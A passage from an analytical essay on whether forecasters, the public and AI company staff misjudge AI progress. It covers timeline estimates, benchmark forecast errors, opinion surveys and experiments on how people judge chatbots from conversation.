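By August, the group had a new method, which shows how much such dates depend on inputs that nobody has measured well. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumes that *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months until *u* reaches some value *U*, at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. The wait is then

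$$d \times \log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up (*u*) of 2, a doubling time (*d*) of 5 months and a target speed-up (*U*) of 20, which give a wait of 21 months. Anthropic's staff reported a typical speed-up of 4 in an internal survey. With that figure and a doubling time of 3.5 months, the wait falls to about nine months. With a current speed-up of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, and his own doubling time, it rises to 44 months.

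The largest revision came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded to METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. They calculated that AI itself was making progress 1.7 times faster. Three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of their model. All of them now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed it down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

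This surprised people who had spent years on the question, but it isn't a scored error like the 12.7% forecast for MATH. The 1.7 is an estimate based on another estimate, and the model would have been much less wrong if the overall speed-up were at the bottom of METR's range.

### Whether the errors share a direction

The three panels that forecast benchmark results before 2026 answered 13 such questions, with four in Steinhardt's first contest, four in the tournament and five in the survey for 2025. AI did better than the panel expected on 11 of them. If the panels were equally likely to overestimate and underestimate AI, and the questions were independent, AI would beat the forecast on 11 or more questions about 1% of the time.

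But the questions weren't independent, because MATH and MMLU appear in two of the panels and a handful of models set most of the records. Two of the 11 underestimates, on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, were also so small that they hardly count as errors. If we treat each panel as one observation, we have three that leaned low, which would happen by chance one time in eight. That is weak evidence of a general tendency to underestimate progress, though the size of the early misses strengthens it somewhat.

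Whether forecasts were too high or too low also depended on who made them. In the tournament, superforecasters with no special knowledge of AI underestimated progress the most, and the experts underestimated it less. The enthusiasts who answered the survey were close on average, and Cotra was mostly too high on the same benchmarks. This pattern is partly inevitable, since people who expect more progress will underestimate it less. The claim that forecasters underestimate AI was therefore fair for the superforecasters in 2022 but a poor description of Cotra in 2025, though a year later she was too low as well.

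Forecasters' underestimates were mostly about mathematics, exams, hacking and revenue. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified three times and expected far more public concern than there was. Revenue and public concern don't measure AI ability, and the errors about them went in opposite directions.

The timing of the errors partly fits the idea that acceleration causes underestimates. Forecasters were too low in 2022, when MATH scores jumped, and again in 2026, when time horizons were growing faster than the long-run trend. But 2025 fits badly, because several well-informed people expected too much even though Epoch AI's faster slope had begun in 2024. Feedback seems to help, but not reliably, since the Hypermind forecasters corrected their mistake on MATH after a year but repeated it on MMLU. Secrecy had some effect too. One participant in both Hypermind's contest and the tournament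 commented under Steinhardt's second report that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score months before it was public.

Even the separate forecasts share people and sources. Lifland predicted MATH in 2021, helped write *AI 2027*, and commented on a draft of Epoch AI's analysis of the 2025 survey, which the AI Futures Project co-wrote. Some tournament forecasters had read Steinhardt's results. Cotra now works at METR. Her 2026 forecast and the expert panel's both used METR's time horizon as their measure, and METR's report prompted the AI Futures Project's revision in November. If METR's measurements overstate recent progress, all three of these underestimates are smaller than they appear.

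## What the public, users and AI company staff believe AI can do

Most people never write down a forecast of AI progress. They form an opinion from a chatbot on their phone, their job or the news. The popular version of the claim is that most of these opinions are out of date. Its two best-known advocates made their cases in February and April 2026.

### Free models and paid models

The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports an argument that Andrej Karpathy made in April. Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla and a member of OpenAI's founding team, wrote that two groups of people were talking past each other. The first group had tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and seen it make silly mistakes. The second group used the newest paid agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, for professional work in programming,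 mathematics and research. Karpathy thought both groups were describing real systems. Voice mode would get very simple questions wrong, while Codex could work for an hour and reorganise an entire codebase.

Users can check how dated voice mode is by asking how recent its knowledge is. Willison (2026) noted that it answered April 2024, about two years out of date. He thought this would surprise many people because they would expect the smartest AI to be the one they can talk to.

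Karpathy also said that even for people who pay, the dramatic gains were in technical fields. A computer can check answers there, which suits reinforcement learning, the training method that rewards a model's good answers. Business customers also pay a lot for programming, so companies put most of their effort into it. Somebody who uses the best model to plan a holiday may therefore see little of the recent progress, and her modest opinion of the model could be about right for that use.

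Matt Shumer, who runs the startup OthersideAI, had made a much broader claim two months earlier. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) described telling an AI what software he wanted, leaving his computer for four hours, and coming back to finished work that needed no corrections. He called the gap between public perception and reality "enormous" and attributed part of it to free versions, which he said were over a year behind the paid ones. At recent rates of progress, a lag that long is enough for people who use free versions to underestimate AI's abilities several-fold. Shumer expected AI to change law, finance, medicine and most other office work as it had changed programming, probably within a few years.

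### The charge of generalising from code

Shumer's essay had more than 55 million views within a day, according to Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*. Kahn, who edits AI coverage at *Fortune*, objected to the essay's leap from programming to all other work. Vredenburgh and Wong, in *Will AI replace coders?*, describe this as a domino argument, with software engineers as the first to fall. Kahn argued that bad code fails to run or fails its tests, so companies can train coding agents automatically and at scale. Legal work and medical treatment plans have no comparable automatic test. Karpathy gave the same reason for the uneven gains, so he and Shumer imply different things about what a lawyer should expect.

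Kahn did mention evidence for Shumer's view. On GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, the best models of late 2025 matched human experts in a wide range of occupations. He discounted this because human experts agreed with one another about the quality of the AI's work only 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. He inferred that an automatic check might be wrong in a third of cases. That inference is too strong. Since experts disagree with each other 29% of the time, much of the grader's 34% disagreement with them probably reflects the same differences of opinion. Experts should also disagree most when two pieces of work are about equally good. The low agreement makes the benchmark noisy, but it isn't evidence that the models are worse than their scores.

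Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, focused on reliability in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*. He complained that Shumer gave no data for his claim that AI could build complex apps without errors, and that he cited METR's time horizons without saying that they refer to a 50% success rate and only to coding. But Marcus agreed that something had changed. He quoted a friend, a skilled programmer, who could now describe a program, leave the AI to write it, and sometimes get the right answer. Shumer said his own results were usually perfect. The two therefore disagree partly about how often AI succeeds, and neither gave a figure.

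Other critics accepted the claim about AI's abilities but disliked the tone. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, agreed that AI could complete long, complex tasks at record speed and objected mainly to the comparison with the start of the Covid pandemic.

Harry McCracken, the technology editor of Fast Company, overestimated Claude on one task and underestimated it on another within a few hours. In the magazine's *AI is still both more and less amazing than we think*, he describes trying the newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, on the day he read Shumer's essay. He asked it about newspaper comics, a subject he knows well. It kept crediting cartoonists with strips they hadn't drawn, and its answers got worse as the conversation went on. These mistakes weren't due to an outdated free model, since Opus 4.6 was one of the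 two models that had prompted Shumer to write. McCracken then asked three chatbots to critique the essay. Two gave him the shallow summary he expected, but Claude raised weaknesses he hadn't thought of.

### The GPT-5 launch

People also judge a new model against what they expected of it. After OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 to widespread disappointment, some people who worry about AI risk argued that the launch had misled policymakers into thinking that progress had stalled, citing mainly David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI. They also suggested that this might happen again, because equally large improvements would impress fewer people each time. The first ChatGPT amazed almost everyone because they had never used anything like it, but later models improved mostly on problems that take some technical training to appreciate.

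Progress had not stalled. By METR's estimates, GPT-5's time horizon was 1.2 to 1.5 times as long as that of o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. The long-run trend predicts a factor of about 1.5 over that period, so GPT-5 was on the trend or slightly below it.

The argument about policymakers is harder to assess because it relies heavily on one official's reaction. Specialists such as Kokotajlo also pushed back their forecasts that year, so policymakers were not alone in expecting slower progress. Impressive launches may instead lead people to overestimate AI. Shumer published his essay four days after OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models, when he was still plainly excited about them.

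### What Americans and Anthropic's staff expect

If the public's impressions of AI are a year or more out of date, ordinary people should rate today's AI much lower than the people who build it do. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked both groups mostly the same questions. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults between 11 and 23 August 2026, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff in the same month. Respondents said when they thought AI would be able to match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The questions were about what would be technically possible, whether or not any company would use it.

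| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study | about 25% | about 25% |
| AI will be able to do so by 2027 | 38% | about 90% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work that AI will be able to do by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% (workers) | over half |

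The first row counts against the popular claim. The staff used frontier models every day, and many of the adults presumably did not, yet the same share of each group thought AI could already carry out a study. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian report on the research, points out that if privileged access to models explained the groups' different expectations, they should also have disagreed about what AI can do now. Instead, they disagreed about how fast it would improve. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public thought AI would never manage it, compared with at most 2% of the staff.

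The agreement may be weaker than it looks. It was closest on the complex tasks, so the groups could still differ about simpler ones. A Korean summary of the full study, Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that 12–21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues excluded those answers. The staff could skip a question but couldn't answer "don't know". Morning Consult also recruited from people who had signed up for online surveys, which leaves out adults who don't use the internet. Weighting by age, education and income can't fully correct for that. The people left out probably know less about AI than those who remained, so the whole population may have a less up-to-date view than the table suggests.

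The similar answers from the public and AI company staff don't show that either group was right. If AI could already run and publish a study in August 2026, about three-quarters of each group underestimated it, and if it couldn't, about a quarter of each group overestimated it. The staff were as divided as the public even though they could have tried it at work, partly because there is no accepted test of whether AI can do this.

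### How far use explains the difference

Karpathy and Shumer both thought that people would change their minds if they used better tools. The survey partly supports this. TecnoAndroid reports that 56% of Americans who regularly use AI at work expected it to manage at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of people who had never used it and 96% of Anthropic's staff. That puts regular users 28 points above people who had never used AI, which is less than half of the 68-point gap between that group and the staff.

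Even those 28 points may not all result from using AI, because people who already expect a lot from it have more reason to start using it. The breakdown is also by how much people use AI, not which model they use, so it can't directly test the free-model explanation. A survey would need to compare people who use free and paid versions for similar work.

Differences between jobs explain some of the rest. Many Americans do physical or service work, which a chatbot can't take over, so they understandably expect AI to do less of their own jobs. But even people in computing, engineering and science put the share of their work that AI could do by 2030 at 33%, or 40% if they used it regularly, compared with the staff's 75%.

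Anthropic's staff also have larger budgets for AI and often try models before their release. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, citing *Business Insider*, reports that Peter McCrory, the company's chief economist and a co-author of the study, said Anthropic was about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI. The staff may therefore have seen changes at work that others will see later. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of staff said a task that suits AI took them a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. These are people's own estimates, though, and Marcus mentions an earlier METR study in which some programmers thought they had become much more productive when they had become less so.

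The staff have a financial interest too. Anthropic sells Claude, and the company's value depends heavily on what investors think AI will be able to do. If that interest simply made staff exaggerate, they should also have exaggerated what AI can do now, but they didn't, at least about running a study. However, optimism about 2030 is safer, because nobody can prove it wrong for several years. An AI company also tends to attract people who already believe that AI will advance quickly. The survey cannot separate this selection from the effects of experience or money, and the 91% measures only how widely staff hold a belief, not whether it will prove true.

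The public expects less of AI than AI company staff do, but still appears to expect it to raise economic growth substantially. Sacher and colleagues used Anthropic's economic model to calculate the growth that each person's answers implied. The median American's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, more than twice last year's 2.2%. The staff's answers implied 17.1%. Both estimates depend on the model's assumptions.

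Opinion may also be moving. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that the share of adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44% when Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in September. With samples of that size, a five-point change is probably more than sampling error. But it was the largest change on any question, so it likely overstates how much opinion shifted overall.

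Claude users' views are closer to the staff's. The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most of their work within a year* describes a survey of about 9,700 of these users, in which more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Users with at least 15 years in their occupation thought AI could do a smaller share of their tasks than users in their first year did, by about 10 percentage points. The veterans might know about parts of the job that newcomers haven't noticed, have harder jobs, or underestimate AI. The survey didn't measure what AI could do with each person's work, so all three explanations remain possible.

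### Wording and the meaning of "smarter"

Small differences in what a pollster asks can affect the results more than a year of AI progress. In November and December 2025, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans through the pollster YouGov. About three-quarters of them rated AI as at least as good as humans at research, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*. Nine months later, when models were considerably better, only about a quarter of the public in the other survey thought that AI could design, run and publish a study. People's opinion of AI probably hadn't fallen that much. Most people have seen a chatbot look something up, which can count as "research", but running a study is much harder.

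An early 2025 survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) has the same problem in a more extreme form. Of the 500 language model users it questioned, 49% said the models were smarter than them. Since 52% of US adults were users, that is about a quarter of all adults, so the public doesn't seem to dismiss AI. But the question doesn't specify a task, so the answer depends on which tasks the user has in mind. A user thinking of general knowledge may say yes and one thinking of running a household may say no, even if they agree on everything the model can do. The answer also depends on how smart users think they are. No measurement could therefore show that 49% is too high or too low.

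Surveys of AI use can also mislead. In the university's follow-up poll, 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week, which Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, reported as a rise from 52% in early 2025. But the 52% included everyone who *ever* used one, of whom about half (27% of adults) did so several times a week or more and the rest (25%) less often. Weekly use in early 2025 was therefore between 27% and 52%, and it may have more than doubled since. If so, far fewer people now have an opinion they formed a year ago and never revised. Many users may still have a weak free model, so the two parts of the popular explanation, old impressions and free versions, need separate tests.

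### A public estimate with a measurement

One survey asked the public to forecast a number that was later measured. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 panel, the public's median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year was 3 hours, and the experts' was 3.4 hours.

At a doubling time of four months, the difference between 3 and 3.4 hours is about three weeks of progress, so the public was barely behind the experts, but both groups were much further behind the models. If the 80% horizon is now seven to ten hours, as a rough conversion from the newest 50% horizons suggests, the public's forecast was about five to seven months too slow and the experts' about four to six. A poll comparing only the two groups would have shown that they nearly agreed, but not that both had made this larger error.

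This is only one fairly technical quantity. Anthropic's staff expect more by 2030 than everyone else does, but that doesn't show that they are right. *AI 2027* also predicted more than most people expected, and progress in 2025 fell short of its scenario.

### Hopes and fears

The most quoted gap between experts and the public is about the effects they expect from AI, rather than what it can do. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024, and a separate group of AI experts. It found that 56% of the experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. More than three-quarters of the experts expected to benefit personally, compared with 24% of the public. Stanford University's annual AI Index has helped publicize this kind of gap.

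People can doubt that AI will be good for the country and still expect it to be powerful. WSOC-TV's *Everyday Americans are much more pessimistic about AI than the experts who work with it* presented the results as a sign that ordinary Americans "aren't buying the hype", but it also reported that the public was more likely than the experts to believe AI would replace many workers. The public saw a greater threat to teachers, musicians and doctors, while the experts were almost twice as likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers. A person who fears that AI will replace her doctor must expect it to be fairly capable, so the public may have expected more from AI than the experts did in several occupations.

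Newer polls can cause the same confusion. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, October 2026) reported that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. Someone could say "too fast" because she has seen how capable the newest agents are, or because she thinks companies are pushing unreliable ones on her. About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Different views on regulation, business and the president, who had opposed slowing AI down, probably explain more of that gap than different beliefs about what a language model can do.

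## How people judge a language model from conversation

Few people who answered these polls are likely to have looked up a benchmark score. They know language models mainly from talking to them, or from screenshots of other people's conversations. A conversation is weak evidence of how capable a model is. The user asks only a few questions and chooses them herself. She often can't check the answers, so she judges them partly by how well they are written.

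### Easy questions

Most everyday questions are easy for any recent model. The time-horizon formula gives a rough idea of how the gap between two models depends on task length. Suppose an older model has a 50% time horizon of one hour and a newer one has a horizon of eight hours. Suppose also that each model's 80% horizon is a fifth as long, in line with what Kwa and colleagues found. On a task that takes a person four hours, the formula predicts a success rate of 23% for the older model and 65% for the newer one. On a question that takes a person one minute, it predicts 97% for the older model and 99.5% for the newer one.

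If a user asks each model 20 of these one-minute questions, there is about an even chance that neither will make a mistake. In that case she will think the two are equally good, although the newer one is about a year ahead at recent rates of progress. The exact figures don't apply to questions about cooking or travel, but if both models already get nearly all her questions right, further progress on hard tasks won't change her impression.

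When two models both give acceptable answers, people may well prefer the weaker model's. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) describes two of these votes. One visitor asked how to write Python code that other people could install, and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13B, a small open model, to GPT-4's. Another, a computer science student, wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV and preferred the list from an even smaller model. Removing those two votes, 0.003% of the total, changed which version of GPT-4 ranked first. Neither visitor necessarily made a mistake, since a small model can write a good list of project ideas, but we can't learn from such a vote which model could build the projects.

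It also takes many votes to detect a small difference. Wilson Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule of thumb for the number of votes, leaving out ties, that give a 90% chance of detecting a preference:

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{(p-\tfrac{1}{2})^2}$$

Here *p* is the share of votes that one of the two models wins. If *p* is 56%, a tester needs about 731 votes, and if it is 75%, 42. Among pairs of models that Arena's visitors had compared often, the median pair needed only 26, so a fairly short test can separate a good model from a bad one. But someone who tries five questions on this month's model and last month's will learn almost nothing about which is better. Lee warns that failing to find a difference is not evidence that two models are equal.

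The user may not reach the model she thinks she is judging. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, ChatGPT automatically sent each question either to a quick model or to a slower reasoning model. thezvi's *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, as finding that ChatGPT treated one of his test problems as easy about two-thirds of the time. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT 5 vs GPT 4o* describes a site where people compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o without knowing which was which. Its creator used a version of GPT-5 that didn't reason and told both models to give short, unformatted answers, because otherwise users could easily tell them apart. This was a reasonable way to compare the models in ordinary conversation, but it couldn't show what GPT-5 gained from reasoning.

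### Fluent answers and long explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They showed participants exam and trivia questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In the first experiment, participants rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 59–60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers, which users don't normally see, were higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time. The models' explanations therefore left out much of the available information about which answers to trust.

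A second experiment varied the length of the explanation and how certain it sounded. Participants were less confident when the explanation began with "I am not sure", as they should have been. Longer explanations made them more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Participants in the first experiment also overestimated the models' accuracy on exam questions, but the size of that error probably doesn't apply to ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right. A participant who expected it to do as well as usual would have overestimated its accuracy. The choice of questions doesn't as easily explain why people could barely tell good answers from bad ones.

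A similar style can also hide a difference in ability between two models. In 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers, hoping to copy its abilities cheaply. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports that the copies picked up ChatGPT's style and followed instructions better, but fell short on facts, programming and problem solving. Paid raters had trouble seeing these shortfalls, so they overestimated the copies and underestimated how far ahead ChatGPT was.

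*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that leaderboards like Arena's measure how persuasive a model's answers to typical questions are, rather than how well it does sustained work. It cites evidence that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Arena and published only the best result. These are good reasons not to use the leaderboard to predict how an agent will do on a long job. But they don't show that people who use the leaderboard overestimate AI in general, because it only compares models with one another.

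### Guessing what else a model can do

A user who has seen a few answers also has to guess how the model will do on questions she hasn't asked. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make this guess. Each participant first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. The researchers then showed the participant how the model had answered a different question and asked whether they wanted to change their estimate. They collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to arithmetic puzzles, in the MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard benchmarks.

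For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small older language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and concentrated the survey on those. BERT's predictions suggest that people make mostly sensible connections. For example, a wrong answer about chemistry makes them doubt the model on metabolism, but a right answer about a television comedy doesn't affect what they expect of its arithmetic. BERT also predicted that people would change their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average probabilities of 46% and 32%.

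These guesses matter because people rely on them to decide what to use a model for. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user tries both and uses the first only for arithmetic. After seeing the second solve a hard calculus problem, she trusts it with all her mathematics, including the single-variable calculus it can't do. She gets more wrong answers from the second model, even though it is at least as good as the first on every topic.

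To see whether this happens with real models, they scored people's estimated beliefs about eight of them with this formula:

$$\ell = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* is the probability the person gives to a correct answer. The number α sets how much more it matters to doubt a wrong answer than to trust a right one. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only if she is at least α/(1+α) sure of its answer, which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1. These are the results for four of the models.

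| Model | Score for a user who needs to be 50% sure | Score for a user who needs to be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored highest in the first column and lowest in the second. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse on the tasks people choose for it, because a short interaction makes people overconfident.

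The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The scores in the second column differ by at most 0.013 and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The beliefs are BERT's estimates of what people would think, and survey participants were not told which model they were judging. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. The scores imply that people would have given GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it failed, and Alpaca about the same. The rescaling also adjusts for how many mistakes each model makes, and GPT-4 made fewer. A more cautious reading is that people were about equally bad at guessing where any of the eight models would fail.

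*Large language models don't behave like people* (MIT, 2024) reports that participants who saw one of a person's answers were quite good at predicting what else that person would get right, but much worse at predicting this for a language model. Generalizing from one answer works for people because their knowledge tends to follow familiar patterns. It works less well for language models because their abilities are more uneven.

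### Inhuman mistakes

One rule people use to judge a language model is that a task that is hard for people must be hard for AI too. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, solved 82% of them and the average person solved 67%, but ChatGPT did no worse on the problems that people found harder. Participants still expected it to, though their confidence in ChatGPT fell with difficulty about half as steeply as their confidence in a person.

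This mistake can make people underrate or overrate a model. Participants lowered their opinion of ChatGPT more after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one, and raised it more after seeing it solve a hard problem than an easy one. Someone who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may decide that it is no good at anything, and someone who sees it pass a medical exam may trust it to count letters.

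Experience didn't fully correct this. In another experiment, participants made 60 choices about whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, and the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, which would get 72% right, compared with 66% for giving everything to the AI. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up giving it everything. When the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box", 15% did. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

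The clearest evidence that odd mistakes make people underestimate AI comes from real answers by Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of answers that parents had rated equally useless. In each pair, one answer misread the question in a way a person might, and the other in a way a person wouldn't. Asked which car seat to buy, for example, a chatbot might explain where to install one, or it might recommend baby food. Among about 900 current or expecting parents, those who saw the stranger mistakes lost much more trust, and 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Dewey was usually right, so the parents who turned it down probably missed out on a useful tool.

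A newer experiment didn't find the same effect on use. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans an AI tool drawing ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors. The errors were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Those who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid 25, a difference that could easily be chance. Errors on easy diagrams did lower participants' expectations of how useful AI would be slightly more than errors on hard ones.

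The set-up may explain some of the disagreement. The diagrams had between three and seven boxes, so even the hard ones weren't very hard, and a mistake on an easy one may not have seemed especially stupid. Participants also saw how many errors the tool had made, a count few people keep when they use a chatbot, and this probably drew their attention to the total.

The bids suggest another error, which Anthis and colleagues didn't set out to study. Someone who cared only about average winnings should have bid 50 cents times the chance of success, or 45 cents for a tool that had been right nine times out of ten. Participants who had seen one error bid 27 cents, as if the chance were 54%. Those who had seen five errors bid 21 cents, as if it were 42%. A 40-point difference in accuracy changed their apparent estimates by only 12 points. This doesn't prove that they underestimated the tool, because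 they had to write their own instructions for it and may have disliked gambling, but they responded weakly to quite clear evidence.

How hard people find a question also gives some indication of how well newer models will do on it. *The Shared Word* (2026), which tests models on Dutch word puzzles, found that models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that, in mathematics and programming, the questions a model is likely to fail differ systematically from those people consider hard. A user who relies on her own sense of difficulty will probably be right more often than not but sometimes badly wrong.

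People may also expect an AI to be more consistent than it is. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants overestimated AI agents relative to themselves and expected an agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against this. This could be compatible with the finding by Vafa and colleagues that one answer usually doesn't change people's expectations, because people could believe that AI is good or bad at everything and still think they learn little from a single trivia question.

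### ELIZA and the Turing test

In 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a chatbot that followed simple rules. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. People still attributed human qualities to it, a tendency researchers now call the ELIZA effect. This effect is the classic reason to think that people overestimate AI from conversation, but for a long time the evidence was mostly anecdotal.

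In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) used ELIZA as a baseline in a modern version of the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In each game, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The judges were psychology students and paid online participants, and they played 1,023 games in total. A judge guessing at random would mistake the AI for the person half the time.

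| AI system | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to write like a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With it, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the actual humans did. The result held for both groups of judges, and UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* mentions a further replication with 15-minute conversations.

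The test is a very poor measure of ability. Judges rated GPT-4o no better than a program from the 1960s, and GPT-4.5's score doubled when the researchers changed only its instructions. Most judges didn't try to test ability. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often cited writing style to explain their verdicts, and some of the more accurate verdicts came from judges who picked the human because that person didn't know something. Bergen told UC San Diego that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence.

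Judges picked ELIZA as the human 23% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of the ELIZA effect than it looks. Some picked it because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI. They had an up-to-date idea of how polite chatbots are, and it misled them. Knowing more about language models or using chatbots more often didn't consistently help judges either.

Other experiments show more directly that people attribute human qualities to models. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) found that people credited models with more mental capacities after seeing them presented as companions. Presenting models as machines or tools changed how much people trusted them, but not which mental capacities people thought they had. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants guessed what GPT-4o would choose when acting for a human user, and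 their guesses were substantially closer to people's actual choices than to GPT-4o's.

None of this shows that people who see a mind in a chatbot also overestimate the work it can do. A lonely user might think a chatbot cares about her and still not trust it with her taxes. The nearest evidence is the experiment in which giving an AI a name and a typing animation led more people to hand it every problem, but that study was small and covered school mathematics.

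### Rising standards

As models improve, their users may also become harder to please. A software engineer who writes nearly all of his code with AI argued in 2026 that this leads experienced people to underestimate AI. Two years earlier he had laughed at models' mistakes, but now mistakes frustrated him because he expected much more. He thought that people who dwell on the remaining flaws don't appreciate how much the models have improved, and so expect too little of the next ones. His evidence was his own experience and the opinions of colleagues who were better at using AI than he was but didn't expect it to replace engineers within ten years. Those colleagues may have good reasons for their view.

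There is now good evidence that people judge the same models more harshly over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024, using only pairs of models that hadn't changed during that time. Visitors could choose a winner, call a tie, or vote that both answers were bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, this share went from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair.

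A change in who was voting can't fully explain this, because the same voters became harsher about the same pairs. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023 had been. Voters still agreed about which model was better, since the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat in 2024. But the records identify voters by network address, which several people can share, and don't include the text of the questions. Chen and colleagues adjusted for language, topic and several measures of difficulty, but people may have begun asking harder questions in ways these measures missed.

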